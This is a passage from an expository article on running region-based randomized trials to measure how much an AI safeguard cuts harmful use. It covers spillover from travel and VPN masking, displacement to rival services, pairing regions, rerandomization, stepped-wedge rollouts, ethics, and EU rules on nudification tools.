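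A set of regions can score highly and still be useless for an experiment. Rolnick and colleagues imagine dividing the US into 200 regions, with 199 in Alaska and one covering the rest of the country. Hardly anyone crosses a border, so the score is high, but the result depends almost entirely on whether the giant region gets the treatment. They suggest choosing the number of regions by simulating responses and by running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same treatment and any difference is due to chance.

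### Which way movement pushes the estimate

Travel makes a safeguard look weaker than it is, but other kinds of movement can make it look stronger. Suppose the treated regions and the control regions would each have 1,000 incidents a month without the safeguard, and the safeguard prevents 30% of the incidents it applies to. The estimated reduction is the control count minus the treated count, divided by the control count.

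| Invented case | Treated count | Control count | Estimated cut | True cut with the safeguard on everywhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody moves | 700 | 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Travel | 730 | 970 | 24.7% | 30% |
| Location masking | 700 | 1,100 | 36.4% | 20% to 30% |
| Shared methods | 735 | 1,050 | 30% | 26.5% |
| Moves to a rival product | 700 | 1,000 | 30% | 20%, counting the rival |

In the travel case, a tenth of each group's use takes place in the other group's regions. The company applies the safeguard by current location but counts incidents by home region. Residents of treated regions therefore cause 630 incidents at home and 100 while away, and residents of control regions cause 900 at home and 70 while away. Counting incidents by where they happen would remove the error if the safeguard only blocks requests made in treated regions. It would not remove the error if the safeguard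 also changes people's habits, because those habits would continue when they travel.

Location masking has the opposite effect. Of the 300 incidents that the safeguard would prevent in the treated regions, 100 go ahead through connections that appear to be in control regions. The true total falls by 200, but the difference between the two counts is 400, because each incident that moved lowers the treated count by one and raises the control count by one.

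The true reduction depends on what these users do after the full launch. If they have no unprotected region left to appear in, the safeguard prevents all 300 and the reduction is 30%. If they find another outlet, the reduction is 20%. The trial's estimate of 36.4% is too high in either case.

Methods of misuse can spread between regions even when users don't move. People in treated regions have a reason to look for new methods, and some of what they find may also work against older protections that are on everywhere. Suppose this raises incidents by 5% in both groups. The estimated cut is still 30%, because a rise common to both groups cancels out, so the comparison misses harm that the safeguard caused. With the safeguard on everywhere, there would be 735 incidents for every 1,000 without it, a cut of 26.5%.

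Publicity can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If people in control regions hear about the safeguard, assume it covers them and cause 950 incidents instead of 1,000, the estimated reduction falls to 26.3%.

Harmful use that moves to a rival product is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect the comparison between regions. If 100 of the 300 prevented incidents happen instead on a competitor's service, or on an open-weight model that users download and run themselves, the company still measures a 30% reduction. That figure is correct for its own product, but the reduction for the public is only 20%.

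Because these errors have different signs, some standard remedies are risky. *Optimizing cluster-based randomized experiments under a monotonicity assumption* (Pouget-Abadie, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage trial that shows which of two ways of grouping units gives the less biased estimate. The method requires, roughly, that spillover always push the estimate in the same direction. For example, if spillover can only shrink the estimate, the grouping with the larger estimate is closer to the truth. In a safeguard trial with both travel and masking, the larger estimate may instead be the one with more double counting.

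A more general check is to randomise in two ways and compare the results. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes trials at Facebook that assigned some people individually and others in whole clusters, in one case by commuting zone. If the two parts of such a trial produce different estimates, people are probably affecting one another. Agreement is less reassuring for a safeguard, because users moving to rival services would not change either estimate.

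### Evidence from regional restrictions

The best measurements of how people move when a restriction applies only in some places come from studies of US age-verification laws. Since January 2023, many states have required websites with substantial adult content to check that users are adults. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked access from most of these states, while its rival XVideos ignored the laws.

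Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance. They used search data from states without a law to estimate what people in states with one would have searched for without it. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. The results held across 3,200 estimates using different reasonable choices of data and method.

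These percentages show the direction of movement but not how much use moved. They come from Google Trends, which reports each search term relative to its own peak, so a 51% loss for one site and a 48.1% gain for another may represent very different numbers of searches. Google Trends also locates people by IP address, so it places users who mask theirs in the wrong state.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. The panel company records where each device belongs, so using a VPN does not change the state a device is assigned to. Brown and colleagues compared devices in states where Pornhub had just closed with devices in states where it had not. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access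 and stayed there. Another 30 continued on restricted sites through masked locations, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped.

The measured effect of the closure therefore depends heavily on which count is used. Pornhub's own location records would presumably have shown viewing in the blocked states falling to almost nothing. When viewing is assigned to each device's home state, time on Pornhub fell by 54%, and time on all adult sites fell by only 8%. An analyst with only the site's records would also have assigned the masked viewing to other states or countries, which is the double counting described above.

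Brown and colleagues could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred the figure for masking by attributing the viewing that remained on blocked sites to VPNs. They also could not observe private browsing or any minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. Still, the effects settled after about a week and stayed stable for the two months they studied, so a trial of ordinary length would have time to detect this kind of movement.

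AI users reacted similarly when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares Italy with a weighted combination of other countries and estimates that the share of searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 percentage points on the first working day of the ban. The rise faded over the next three days, perhaps only because people had found what they were looking for. Searches show when people start to mask their location, but give little indication of how many continue. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper on the ban, therefore also uses daily user numbers for Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

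The closure of Pornhub and the Italian ban shut out everyone, including people with no harmful purpose. A filter that stops only harmful requests gives most users no reason to move. But the trial counts incidents caused by the people the filter does stop, so much of the harm could move even if few users do.

Restrictions on Grok, xAI's chatbot, came closer to a regional safeguard. In January 2026, after a backlash over sexualised images of women and children, the social network X announced two changes at once. According to the German broadcaster DW, X stopped all users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing through the Grok account, and blocked people from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that some governments had already banned or warned against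 Grok.

The editing limit applied everywhere, so it had no control regions. Nobody could learn much about the regional block from incident counts alone either, because it covered countries chosen by their laws, and those countries may also differ from others in policing and public attention. A company cannot randomise a restriction where the law requires it, but it could randomly choose which of the other countries gets the same block next.

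A change to Google's warning for people who search for child sexual abuse material shows how fragile a comparison between a few countries can be. In February 2025 Google replaced a message about reporting such material with one that stressed the consequences of seeking it and linked to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new message with five that never had a warning. It covered sessions with at least one such search, about 697,000 in the first group and 372,000 in the second. The share of sessions in which the user searched for such material again fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0).

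About five weeks after the launch, the effect briefly shrank. Umbach and colleagues traced this to news in the comparison countries, where Danish police had arrested a former politician and Austrian police had acted against violent vigilantes. Curious readers probably made a single search each, which lowered the rate of repeat searches there for reasons unrelated to deterrence. With only five comparison countries, two local stories distorted the control group. Using fewer, larger regions to limit spillover makes a trial more vulnerable to such events. The outcome also covers only one session on one search engine, so a person who left to search elsewhere would count as deterred.

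British police also tried a warning, aimed at people who wanted to buy denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or a gamer's connection offline by flooding it with traffic. From late December 2017 to June 2018, they paid for search advertisements, shown only in the UK, saying that such attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on UK and US addresses, with both scaled to 100 in June 2016. The slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 while the advertisements ran, and the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

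The contrast is striking, but it comes from a single treated country that was not chosen at random. On 19 December 2017, just before the campaign, a British court sentenced a man involved in a large attack service. Collier and colleagues linked that sentence to a 20% drop in attacks on the UK that lasted three weeks. The sentence may partly explain why attacks were flat at the start of the campaign, but it can hardly explain why they stayed flat for six months.

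Spillover between regions does not always depend on distance. After police shut down Webstresser, a large seller of denial-of-service attacks, in April 2018, recorded attacks fell by 21% worldwide for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. Several police interventions barely affected France, perhaps because French-speaking buyers have their own market. For methods of misuse that spread through online forums, region boundaries that follow language may therefore limit spillover better than boundaries that follow mountain ranges.

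### Limiting and measuring movement

A buffer zone is a strip between treated and control regions that analysts leave out of the count. It reduces the effects of commuting and of contact between neighbours, but not those of masking or online forums, which don't depend on distance. Leaving out the buffer also changes what the trial measures, and if the safeguard works differently there than elsewhere, the estimate shifts, as it did when the two largest invented regions were left out.

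Analysts can use the same geography to look for spillover. If incidents rise more in control regions next to treated ones than in distant control regions, travel or local contact is a likely cause. If they rise equally in all control regions, the cause could be masking, shared methods or ordinary growth, and analysts cannot distinguish these by distance.

The most useful protection is to assign each account to a home region, the one where most of its conversations took place in the baseline period. The company then applies the safeguard and counts incidents by home region, so a user from a treated region keeps the safeguard when travelling or masking their location. In the invented example, this returns the counts to 700 and 1,000 for both travel and masking.

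Accounts without a history are the weak point because people can open new ones during the trial. Rolnick and colleagues note that users can have several sign-ins and make many searches while signed out. The company has to assign new accounts by another rule, such as billing country or current location, and should report their incidents separately. If the 100 extra incidents in the masking example came from new accounts in control regions, analysts would see 1,000 incidents from established accounts and an unusual number from new ones. Dropping new accounts would be a mistake because some belong to people who have moved and others to genuine newcomers.

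Assigning users to home regions does not account for harmful use that moves to a competitor's product. A browsing panel like the one Brown and colleagues used can show whether people in treated regions spend more time on other AI products, but not what they ask for. Competing companies could run the same frozen classifier and exchange regional totals without exchanging conversations. Investigators can rarely observe both the service people leave and the one they move to. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes an exception in which police seized AlphaBay, an illegal online market, and many of its users moved to another, Hansa, without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring it.

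Use of open-weight models is even harder to track, because people can run them on their own computers without leaving a record with any company. The remaining option is to count harm where it reaches victims. Collier and colleagues did this with decoy machines that recorded attacks regardless of who had sold them. When one seller went offline, others often took over its customers, and the total number of attacks stayed steady. In a trial based only on that seller's records, the shutdown would have looked like a success.

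The same approach could work for AI-generated scam messages or abusive images that turn up on other platforms, though analysts would know the victim's region better than the user's. Collier and colleagues could accept this limitation because they had reason to think that attackers mostly chose targets in their own country. Scammers often target people in other countries, so a regional count of their victims may be a poor guide to which users had the safeguard.

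## Pairing regions and choosing which gets the safeguard first

Once a company has fixed its regions, it has to decide which get the safeguard first. If it draws six of the twelve invented regions at random, the result depends mostly on which group each of the two largest lands in. To reduce the role of luck, analysts pair regions with similar amounts of harmful use before the trial, then randomly choose one from each pair to get the safeguard first, so that every treated region has a similar control region. Vaver and Koehler tried a looser version for advertising. They ranked regions by size, divided the list into groups and drew one region from each group for treatment. This made confidence intervals about 10% narrower than an unrestricted draw.

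### Choosing the baseline weeks

Pairing only helps if regions that were alike in the baseline period would have stayed alike during the trial without the safeguard. Recent weeks are usually the best guide, but a trial in December may resemble the previous December more than it resembles October. Chen, Longfils and Remy (2021), in *Trimmed Match Design for Randomized Paired Geo Experiments*, describe an advertising trial planned for eight weeks, including two to capture delayed sales. They held back data from the same eight weeks of the previous year to test the pairs, and formed the pairs using data from after those weeks.

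AI services change faster than shops, so last year's data may come from a different product with different users. A sensible baseline period starts after the last major model release and ends before the company announces the safeguard, since people may change their behaviour once they know it is coming.

Small regions need a longer baseline. Even if incidents are independent of one another, the monthly count in a region that averages 250 will typically be about 16 (the square root of 250) above or below that average. The count will vary more if a few people cause many of the incidents. Two such regions can therefore match closely one month and not the next.

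### Measuring the distance between two regions

To compare two regions, analysts need a single number for how different they are. Chen and colleagues use the weekly counts. If Y_g(w) is the number of incidents in region g in week w, the distance between regions g and h is

D(g, h) = √( Σ_w [Y_g(w) − Y_h(w)]² )

Chen and colleagues suggest weeks for a trial that lasts a few weeks, because weekly totals smooth out the difference between weekdays and weekends, and months for a trial that lasts a few months. Comparing weeks instead of the overall total matters when regions have different busy periods, as in this separate invented example:

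| Region (invented) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Q | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| R | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| S | 170 | 80 | 250 |

Matching on total incidents pairs P with Q and R with S, since the totals within each pair differ by only 10. But the weekly distance within each pair is about 135. Pairing P with R and Q with S reduces it to about 28. In a trial run during a week like either of these two weeks, each pair would start with a gap of 20 incidents instead of 90 or 100.

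mlsynth's *Parallel-Trends Supergeo Design (PANGEO)*, the documentation of a software tool for regional trials, goes further and ignores constant differences in size. Its method looks for regions whose counts rise and fall together. In a simulation where regions had the same average but different seasonal patterns, it estimated the effect about 30 times more precisely than matching on one number did. That simulation suits the method, of course, and ignoring size is risky when harmful use grows by percentages. If incidents grow by 10% everywhere, region A gains 400 and region B only 300, so the gap between them widens although both grew at the same rate.

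### Finding the best pairs

The twelve invented regions can form 10,395 different sets of six pairs. For the 210 US market areas, the number of possible sets has 199 digits, so no computer can try them all.

One shortcut is to pair the two closest regions, then the two closest of the rest, and so on. A *Comment* (2009) on a trial of health insurance in Mexico compares this "greedy" method with others. Its early pairs may leave poor matches for the remaining regions. For example, if four regions have 100, 200, 290 and 390 incidents, the greedy method pairs 200 with 290 and leaves 100 with 390, so the differences add up to 380. Pairing 100 with 200 and 290 with 390 gives a total of 200.

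Optimal non-bipartite matching finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Ordinary (bipartite) matching pairs treated units with untreated ones. Here, as *A Non-Bipartite Matching Framework for Difference-in-Differences with General Treatment Types* (2025) explains, there are no such groups in advance, so any region can be paired with any other. Fast algorithms for this have existed since the 1960s, and the free R package nbpMatching includes one.

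*Efficient Balanced Treatment Assignments for Experimentation* (2020) considers a looser design than optimal pairing. The design links each region to its nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour already has a partner, and gives linked regions opposite treatments. Either design can be more precise, depending on the data, but pairs are easier to explain and check, which helps when a regulator will read the result.

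If each region has only one number, such as its monthly total, sorting the regions by that number and pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives the smallest total distance. Suppose the twelve invented regions have baseline counts equal to the monthly counts given earlier for no safeguard. The pairs are then A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H, I–J and K–L. A and B differ by 1,000 incidents, and no other pair differs by more than 20.

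Optimal pairing and pairing by rank can perform very differently with weekly data. In the advertising trial described above, Chen and colleagues tried both on daily revenue data from most of the 210 market areas. Optimal pairing cut the predicted root-mean-square error (the typical distance of an estimate from the true value) by up to a factor of three compared with pairing by rank.

That factor is the largest gain among designs with different numbers of pairs, and it comes from simulated trials on past data. The real trial paired regions by rank because Chen and colleagues had not yet built the optimal method into their software. Revenue also has strong seasonal patterns that an algorithm can use. Where harmful incidents are rare, most of the weekly variation may be chance, in which case the gain will probably be smaller.

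The variance of the estimate depends on the squares of the differences within pairs, so minimising the total distance does not necessarily minimise the variance. One pair that is 1,000 incidents apart adds as much variance as a hundred pairs that are 100 apart. Chen and colleagues knew this but chose to minimise the sum of the unsquared distances, so that a few extreme pairs would not dominate the choice of the others. An analyst who uses their method should therefore check the worst pair as well as the total.

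### Testing the pairs on other weeks

An algorithm that searches thousands of combinations will find some regions that were alike only by chance. If analysts judge the pairs on the same weeks they used to form them, the pairs will look better than they are. Chen and colleagues measured this in 5,000 simulated data sets of 100 regions each. They formed pairs from the latest four weeks and used the two weeks before those to predict a trial's error. The prediction was almost identical to the error in the two weeks after the pairing weeks. Predictions made from the pairing weeks were significantly too low.

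The test is a dry run in which analysts simulate the trial many times, with different draws, on data from the held-back weeks. No region had the safeguard then, so any effect they find is an error. Suppose the held-back month in the invented example has the same counts as the month used for pairing. There are 64 possible draws, because either region in each of the six pairs could get the safeguard first. With the crude estimate from the first section (twice the control total minus twice the treated total), the dry run would typically show a false decrease or increase of about 2,000 incidents. That error is 15.5% of all incidents, nearly as large as the real reduction of 19.1%. The company would learn before the launch that this design is too weak, and that the A–B pair is the reason.

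### Matching on likely causes of unequal effects

Two regions can have the same number of incidents and still respond differently to the safeguard. Suppose both have 500 a month, and the safeguard would cut harmful use by 10% in one and 30% in the other, preventing 200 incidents a month across the pair. The crude estimate is 100 if the first region gets the safeguard and 300 if the second does. These average to the correct 200, so the mismatch causes no bias, but each estimate is off by 100 incidents, and matching on counts cannot remove that error.

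Analysts should therefore also match regions on characteristics that may change how well the safeguard works. One is language, because filters catch more misuse in some languages than in others. Another is age mix, because an age check can do little in a region where nearly all users are adults. The type of misuse also matters, because a filter built to stop scams will not do much where most incidents are harassment. In the invented example, a company might detect in advance that users in A and B are more practised by measuring the share who rephrase a request after an existing filter refuses it.

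Pairing regions that speak the same language also lets the company estimate the safeguard's effect separately for that language, although the estimate will be rough if there are few pairs.

The usual way to combine several characteristics is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(g, h) = √( (x_g − x_h)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x_g − x_h) )

Here x_g lists the characteristics of region g, and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. The formula scales each difference by how much that characteristic usually varies, so the result is the same whether age is in years or months. It also avoids counting the same difference twice when two characteristics nearly always go together. mlsynth instead lets analysts set a weight for each characteristic, though according to its documentation, higher weights make the match on past counts worse.

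That trade-off is severe with few regions. Matching twelve regions on language, age, misuse type and size at once would leave most of them without a good match. No published trials show which characteristics matter, so analysts have to guess. Matching on one or two well-chosen characteristics will probably work better than matching on ten.

### The draw

Within each pair, a coin toss or a random number generator decides which region gets the safeguard. Someone outside the product team should run the draw, and the company should record the pairs beforehand so that nobody can rearrange them afterwards. The table shows the crude estimate for each invented pair under both outcomes of the draw.

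| Pair (invented) | Baseline difference | Estimate if the first is treated | Estimate if the second is treated | Incidents truly prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A–B | 1,000 | −1,200 | 2,600 | 700 |
| C–D | 20 | 560 | 628 | 594 |
| E–F | 10 | 460 | 494 | 477 |
| G–H | 10 | 286 | 320 | 303 |
| I–J | 5 | 230 | 247 | 238.5 |
| K–L | 5 | 140 | 157 | 148.5 |

In every row, the average of the two possible estimates is the true number, so the total is also unbiased. Its standard deviation is about 1,900 incidents, compared with about 7,900 for a draw without pairs. Nearly all of that comes from pair A–B. The other five pairs together have a standard deviation of only 43, which is why analysts are tempted to leave out A and B or combine them with other regions.

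This only works if the draw is random. If managers gave A the safeguard first because it has the most incidents, the estimate would average 561 instead of 2,461.

### Redrawing an unbalanced assignment

Randomising within pairs can still produce unbalanced groups. With six pairs, there is a 1 in 64 chance that the region with more incidents gets the safeguard in every pair. The more characteristics analysts check, the more likely they are to find an imbalance. *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments* (2016) gives a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent characteristics will differ significantly between the groups at the usual 5% level.

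If a draw leaves the groups too imbalanced, analysts can discard it and redraw until an assignment passes a limit they set before the first draw. Morgan and Rubin worked out the theory in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (2012). *Better Experimental Design by Hybridizing Binary Matching with Imbalance Optimization* (2020) combines redrawing with pairing, by keeping the pairs fixed and redrawing only which region in each pair gets the treatment. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether the larger region gets the treatment in about half of the pairs, and whether the estimated effect on past data is close to zero.

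If the rule accepts a draw, it must also accept the same draw with the treated and control regions swapped, so that the errors of the two draws cancel. A rule that rejects only draws in which the treated regions had more incidents would bias the estimate.

Redrawing also makes the analysis harder. *Rerandomization with Diminishing Covariate Imbalance and Diverging Number of Covariates* (2021) notes that analysts often ignore the redrawing and analyse the trial as if they had drawn once. They then tend to overstate the uncertainty and lose some of the precision they gained by redrawing. To avoid this, they can compare their estimate with what it would have been under every draw the rule allows.

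A strict rule for accepting draws can leave too few for a test based on the lottery. This test measures how often a result at least as large would occur if the safeguard did nothing. The actual draw and its mirror image always count, so the smallest possible p-value for P pairs is 2/2^P. For six pairs that is 3.1%, and mlsynth therefore treats six as the minimum for a result below 5%. Chen and colleagues recommend at least ten. If the company accepts only draws in which the treated and control totals differ by less than 1,000 incidents, 28 of the 64 possible draws for six pairs pass. The smallest possible p-value then rises to 7.1%, so no result, however large, could reach the 5% level.

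Redrawing would gain the company almost nothing, because A and B are always in opposite groups, so even the best draw leaves a gap of 950 incidents. Redrawing helps more in a trial with dozens of pairs and several characteristics, where analysts can reject the worst tenth of draws and still have many thousands left.

### Leaving regions unprotected

In the invented example, about 1,230 preventable incidents happen on average during a one-month trial, half of the 2,461 that the safeguard would prevent everywhere. The number varies only slightly with the random assignment, between 1,173 and 1,288, because exactly one region in each pair has the safeguard during the trial.

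Medical researchers have long debated when such a delay is acceptable. Their usual condition is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about whether people are better off with the treatment. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, argue that delaying treatment requires equipoise just as much as refusing it permanently does. Getting the treatment eventually does not help a person who suffers the harm while waiting. But they accept several kinds of uncertainty, including how large the effect is, whether the treatment works in a particular setting, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

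Many AI safeguards meet that condition. A filter may do well against red teams and still prevent little real misuse, or push it elsewhere. It may also refuse a nurse's question about overdoses or suspend a researcher's account, so people in control regions avoid some harm as well as missing some protection. A company would find it harder to claim uncertainty about a tool that blocks known images of child sexual abuse. Such a tool has almost no effect on legitimate users, and a company that has one ready should switch it on everywhere.

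In many trials, the better argument for a lottery is that the launch has to happen in stages anyway, so the lottery adds no delay. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, find this the most convincing justification. They see no ethical justification for delaying a launch only to measure its effect unless there is equipoise.

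When a company has to introduce the safeguard in stages, a lottery can still prevent fewer incidents than starting with the largest regions. Suppose the company can equip only six regions in the first month. Starting with the six largest, A to F, would leave 690 preventable incidents in the others, compared with about 1,230 under a lottery within pairs. If each incident has a victim, the lottery gives the company a better estimate but protects at least about 540 fewer people.

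Whether that is worth it depends on what the company does with the result. If the trial led the company to improve the safeguard so that it cut harmful use in A and B by 20% instead of 10%, the improvement would prevent another 700 incidents a month and offset all 1,230 in under two months. If the company would keep the safeguard unchanged whatever the trial found, the trial would have little benefit to justify the harm.

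Consent is also difficult because the victims of a scam or a fake nude image may never have used the product, so a notice in its terms of service would not reach them. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials* names two standard guides on consent when researchers randomise whole groups, the Ottawa Statement and the 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences. Both come from health research, and a company testing its own product may have no outside committee to apply them. The company could still ask such a committee to review the plan, including whether measuring the safeguard's effect justifies exposing people to the risk of harm.

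### Staged rollout in random order

A company can extend the lottery from two launch dates to several. In a stepped-wedge trial, all regions start without the treatment, and more get it at each step, in random order, until all have it. On a chart, the treated area looks like a wedge with steps. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) found only 12 studies or plans that used it. The design has since become common in public health, and *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* covers 85 reports from that part of Africa alone.

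The twelve invented regions could form three groups by size, A–D, E–H and I–L. The company randomly orders the regions within each group and extends the safeguard to one region from each group every month. Three regions have the safeguard in the first month, six in the second, nine in the third and all twelve in the fourth. On average, about 3,690 incidents happen that launching everywhere in the first month would have prevented, three times as many as in the one-month trial. Regions within a group also match less closely than regions within a pair, since C and D now share a group with A and B.

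In return, the company gets three months of comparisons and can see whether the safeguard weakens as users learn to avoid it. It can make these comparisons only while some regions have the safeguard and others don't. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025), which analyses a palliative care trial, therefore leaves out everyone treated before the rollout began or after it ended.

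The main danger is mistaking a change over time for an effect of the safeguard, because more regions have the safeguard later in the trial than earlier. Hargreaves and colleagues call comparisons of a region before and after its launch horizontal, and comparisons between regions in the same period vertical. Only vertical comparisons rely on the randomisation. Most published analyses mix the two, so a company should also report the vertical estimate on its own. Critics of the stepped-wedge design for Ebola vaccine trials raised the same issue, arguing that changes in infection rates and in people's precautions would make it hard to tell how well a vaccine worked. Misuse of AI can change as fast as an epidemic, for instance when someone publishes a new jailbreak.

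A long rollout also gives the company time to change the safeguard. Prost and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run such trials. A team introducing health insurance in Burkina Faso adjusted its publicity during the rollout. A Scottish team that wanted to make doctors' prescribing safer could see early results from each practice, and wrote down in advance what it would do at every stage to avoid being tempted to make changes. If users defeat an AI filter in the first three regions, the safety team will want to fix it before the next three. It should do so if the flaw is serious, but it must then report that later regions got a different safeguard.

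Ideally, regions should not know when their turn will come, according to the *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*. Clinics often need to know so that they can prepare, but users of an AI service don't, and a published schedule would tell people with bad intentions how long they have before the safeguard arrives and which regions to pretend to be in. The company can give the schedule to a regulator or an outside reviewer before the draw and publish it afterwards.

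### Stopping the trial early

Before the draw, the company should also write down what would make it end the trial. One rule can be to switch the safeguard on everywhere, without waiting for a statistical test, if serious incidents in the control regions pass a fixed number or a death appears to be linked to the kind of misuse the safeguard targets. Another rule can cover harm from the safeguard itself, such as a filter blocking people who ask for help in a crisis.

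A rule for stopping early because the safeguard clearly works needs more care, since repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. If analysts test the difference after each of four weeks and stop the first time it is significant at the 5% level, they will wrongly conclude that a safeguard with no effect makes a difference about 13% of the time. Requiring a p-value below roughly 1.8% at each test brings that false positive rate back to 5%. But six pairs can never produce a p-value below 3.1%, so a trial with six pairs could never stop early under that rule. It would need at least seven, and with so few pairs it would still have to rely mainly on the emergency rule to stop early.

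Trials that stop early because the effect looks large tend to overestimate it, since they are more likely to stop in a week when chance made the safeguard look more effective than it is. A company that stops for this reason should say so when it reports the reduction.

### Regions where the law requires the safeguard

In some places the law requires a safeguard, so the company can't choose when to add it. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For companies that put AI systems on the market, the ban covers tools built for this purpose. It also covers general tools that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of them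 without much technical work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

A company whose image generator would produce such pictures without its filter therefore cannot leave the filter off in some EU countries to run a trial. It is less clear whether a company may run a trial of an additional filter. The regulation's introductory text treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company whose existing protection meets that standard could argue that it may add another filter in stages. That argument is weaker if the company's own tests already show that the new filter is much better. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

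The word "demonstrably" also gives companies a reason to measure. A trial in countries without such a law could show how much a filter reduces this kind of abuse, but applying the result to Europe would mean assuming users there respond the same way. For this harm, many people would object to leaving the filter off anywhere.

A change in the law can also interrupt a trial. Prost and colleagues report that when the rules on who should receive HIV treatment changed during a study in Zambia, the researchers kept the old criterion for their evaluation. A company cannot keep withholding a safeguard once it becomes mandatory, so it should check for upcoming deadlines before it fixes the length of the trial.

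Before forming pairs, analysts should exclude from the lottery any region where the law requires the safeguard. If they keep such a region as a treated one and compare it with one without the law, they cannot separate the effect of the safeguard from the effects of the law, the police and the public debate around it. After the exclusion, the estimated reduction applies only to the regions that were in the lottery. Excluding even one region can leave another with a much worse match. If the law required the safeguard in B, the company would have eleven regions left, and the closest match for A would be C, which has 3,000 fewer incidents.

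## Estimating the reduction and planning the size of the trial

At the end of the trial, the company has one count for each region, taken with the safeguard in half of them and without it in the rest. The simplest estimate of the overall reduction takes the difference within each pair, adds up the differences, doubles the sum and divides by the number of incidents in the baseline period:

R̂ = 2 × Σₖ (Cₖ − Tₖ) / B

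Here Cₖ and Tₖ are the numbers of incidents during the trial in the control and treated regions of pair k, and B is the total number across all regions in a baseline period as long as the trial. This is the crude estimate from the earlier sections, divided by baseline incidents to give a percentage.

### Why the estimate is right on average

Consider a pair made up of regions 1 and 2. If the lottery gives the safeguard to region 1, the difference is Y₂(0) − Y₁(1). If it gives the safeguard to region 2, the difference is Y₁(0) − Y₂(1). Each happens half the time, so twice the average difference is

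[Y₁(0) − Y₁(1)] + [Y₂(0) − Y₂(1)]

This is exactly the number of incidents that the safeguard prevents in the two regions together, even if the regions differ or the safeguard works better in one than in the other. Statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Mann, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2024) point out in *A General Framework for Design-Based Treatment Effect Estimation in Paired Cluster-Randomized Experiments* that it is unbiased but usually impractical on its own, because it varies so much when the regions in a pair differ in size.

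The variance comes from the same two outcomes. One lies above the true number for the pair and the other lies equally far below it. The lottery treats each pair independently, so the squared distances add up:

Var(R̂) = (1/B²) × Σₖ {[Yₖ₁(0) + Yₖ₁(1)] − [Yₖ₂(0) + Yₖ₂(1)]}²

If the safeguard cuts harmful use by the same share c in both regions of a pair, that pair's term is (2 − c)² times the squared gap between the numbers of incidents the two regions would have without it. *Supergeo Design* (Chen, Doudchenko and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar sum of squared gaps for advertising trials.

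In the twelve invented regions, the estimated reduction averages 19.1% across the possible lottery draws, with a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points. Almost all of that variation comes from pair A–B. The company will estimate a reduction of 3.7% if the lottery assigns the safeguard to the larger region in every pair, and 34.5% if it assigns it to the smaller region in every pair.

### Totals, rates and weights

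Dividing by baseline incidents works only if the number of incidents would have stayed about the same without the safeguard. Suppose incidents grow by 25% everywhere for unrelated reasons. The safeguard then prevents 25% more incidents, so the estimated reduction averages 23.9% although the true reduction is still 19.1%.

Dividing by twice the control count instead solves this problem, since the control regions grow too. But the denominator then depends on the draw, which causes a small bias, and in the example the average estimate falls from 19.1% to 18.1%. The standard deviation also falls, to 13.4 points, so the typical error is smaller despite the bias. *Design-based theory for cluster rerandomization* (2022) describes a similar trade-off, in which dividing by the sizes of the groups actually drawn adds some bias but often lowers the mean squared error. This kind of bias disappears as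 the number of pairs grows.

Comparing rates can introduce a more persistent bias. Suppose one region in a pair has 300,000 users and 300 incidents, and the other has 100,000 users and 100 incidents, so both start with a rate of 100 per 100,000 users. The safeguard would cut incidents by 10% in the larger region and 30% in the smaller, preventing 30 in each, or 15% of the 400 overall. Comparing rates would give an estimated reduction of 10% if the larger region were treated and 30% if the smaller one were. The average of these estimates is 20%, and adding more pairs like this one would not bring it closer to 15%.

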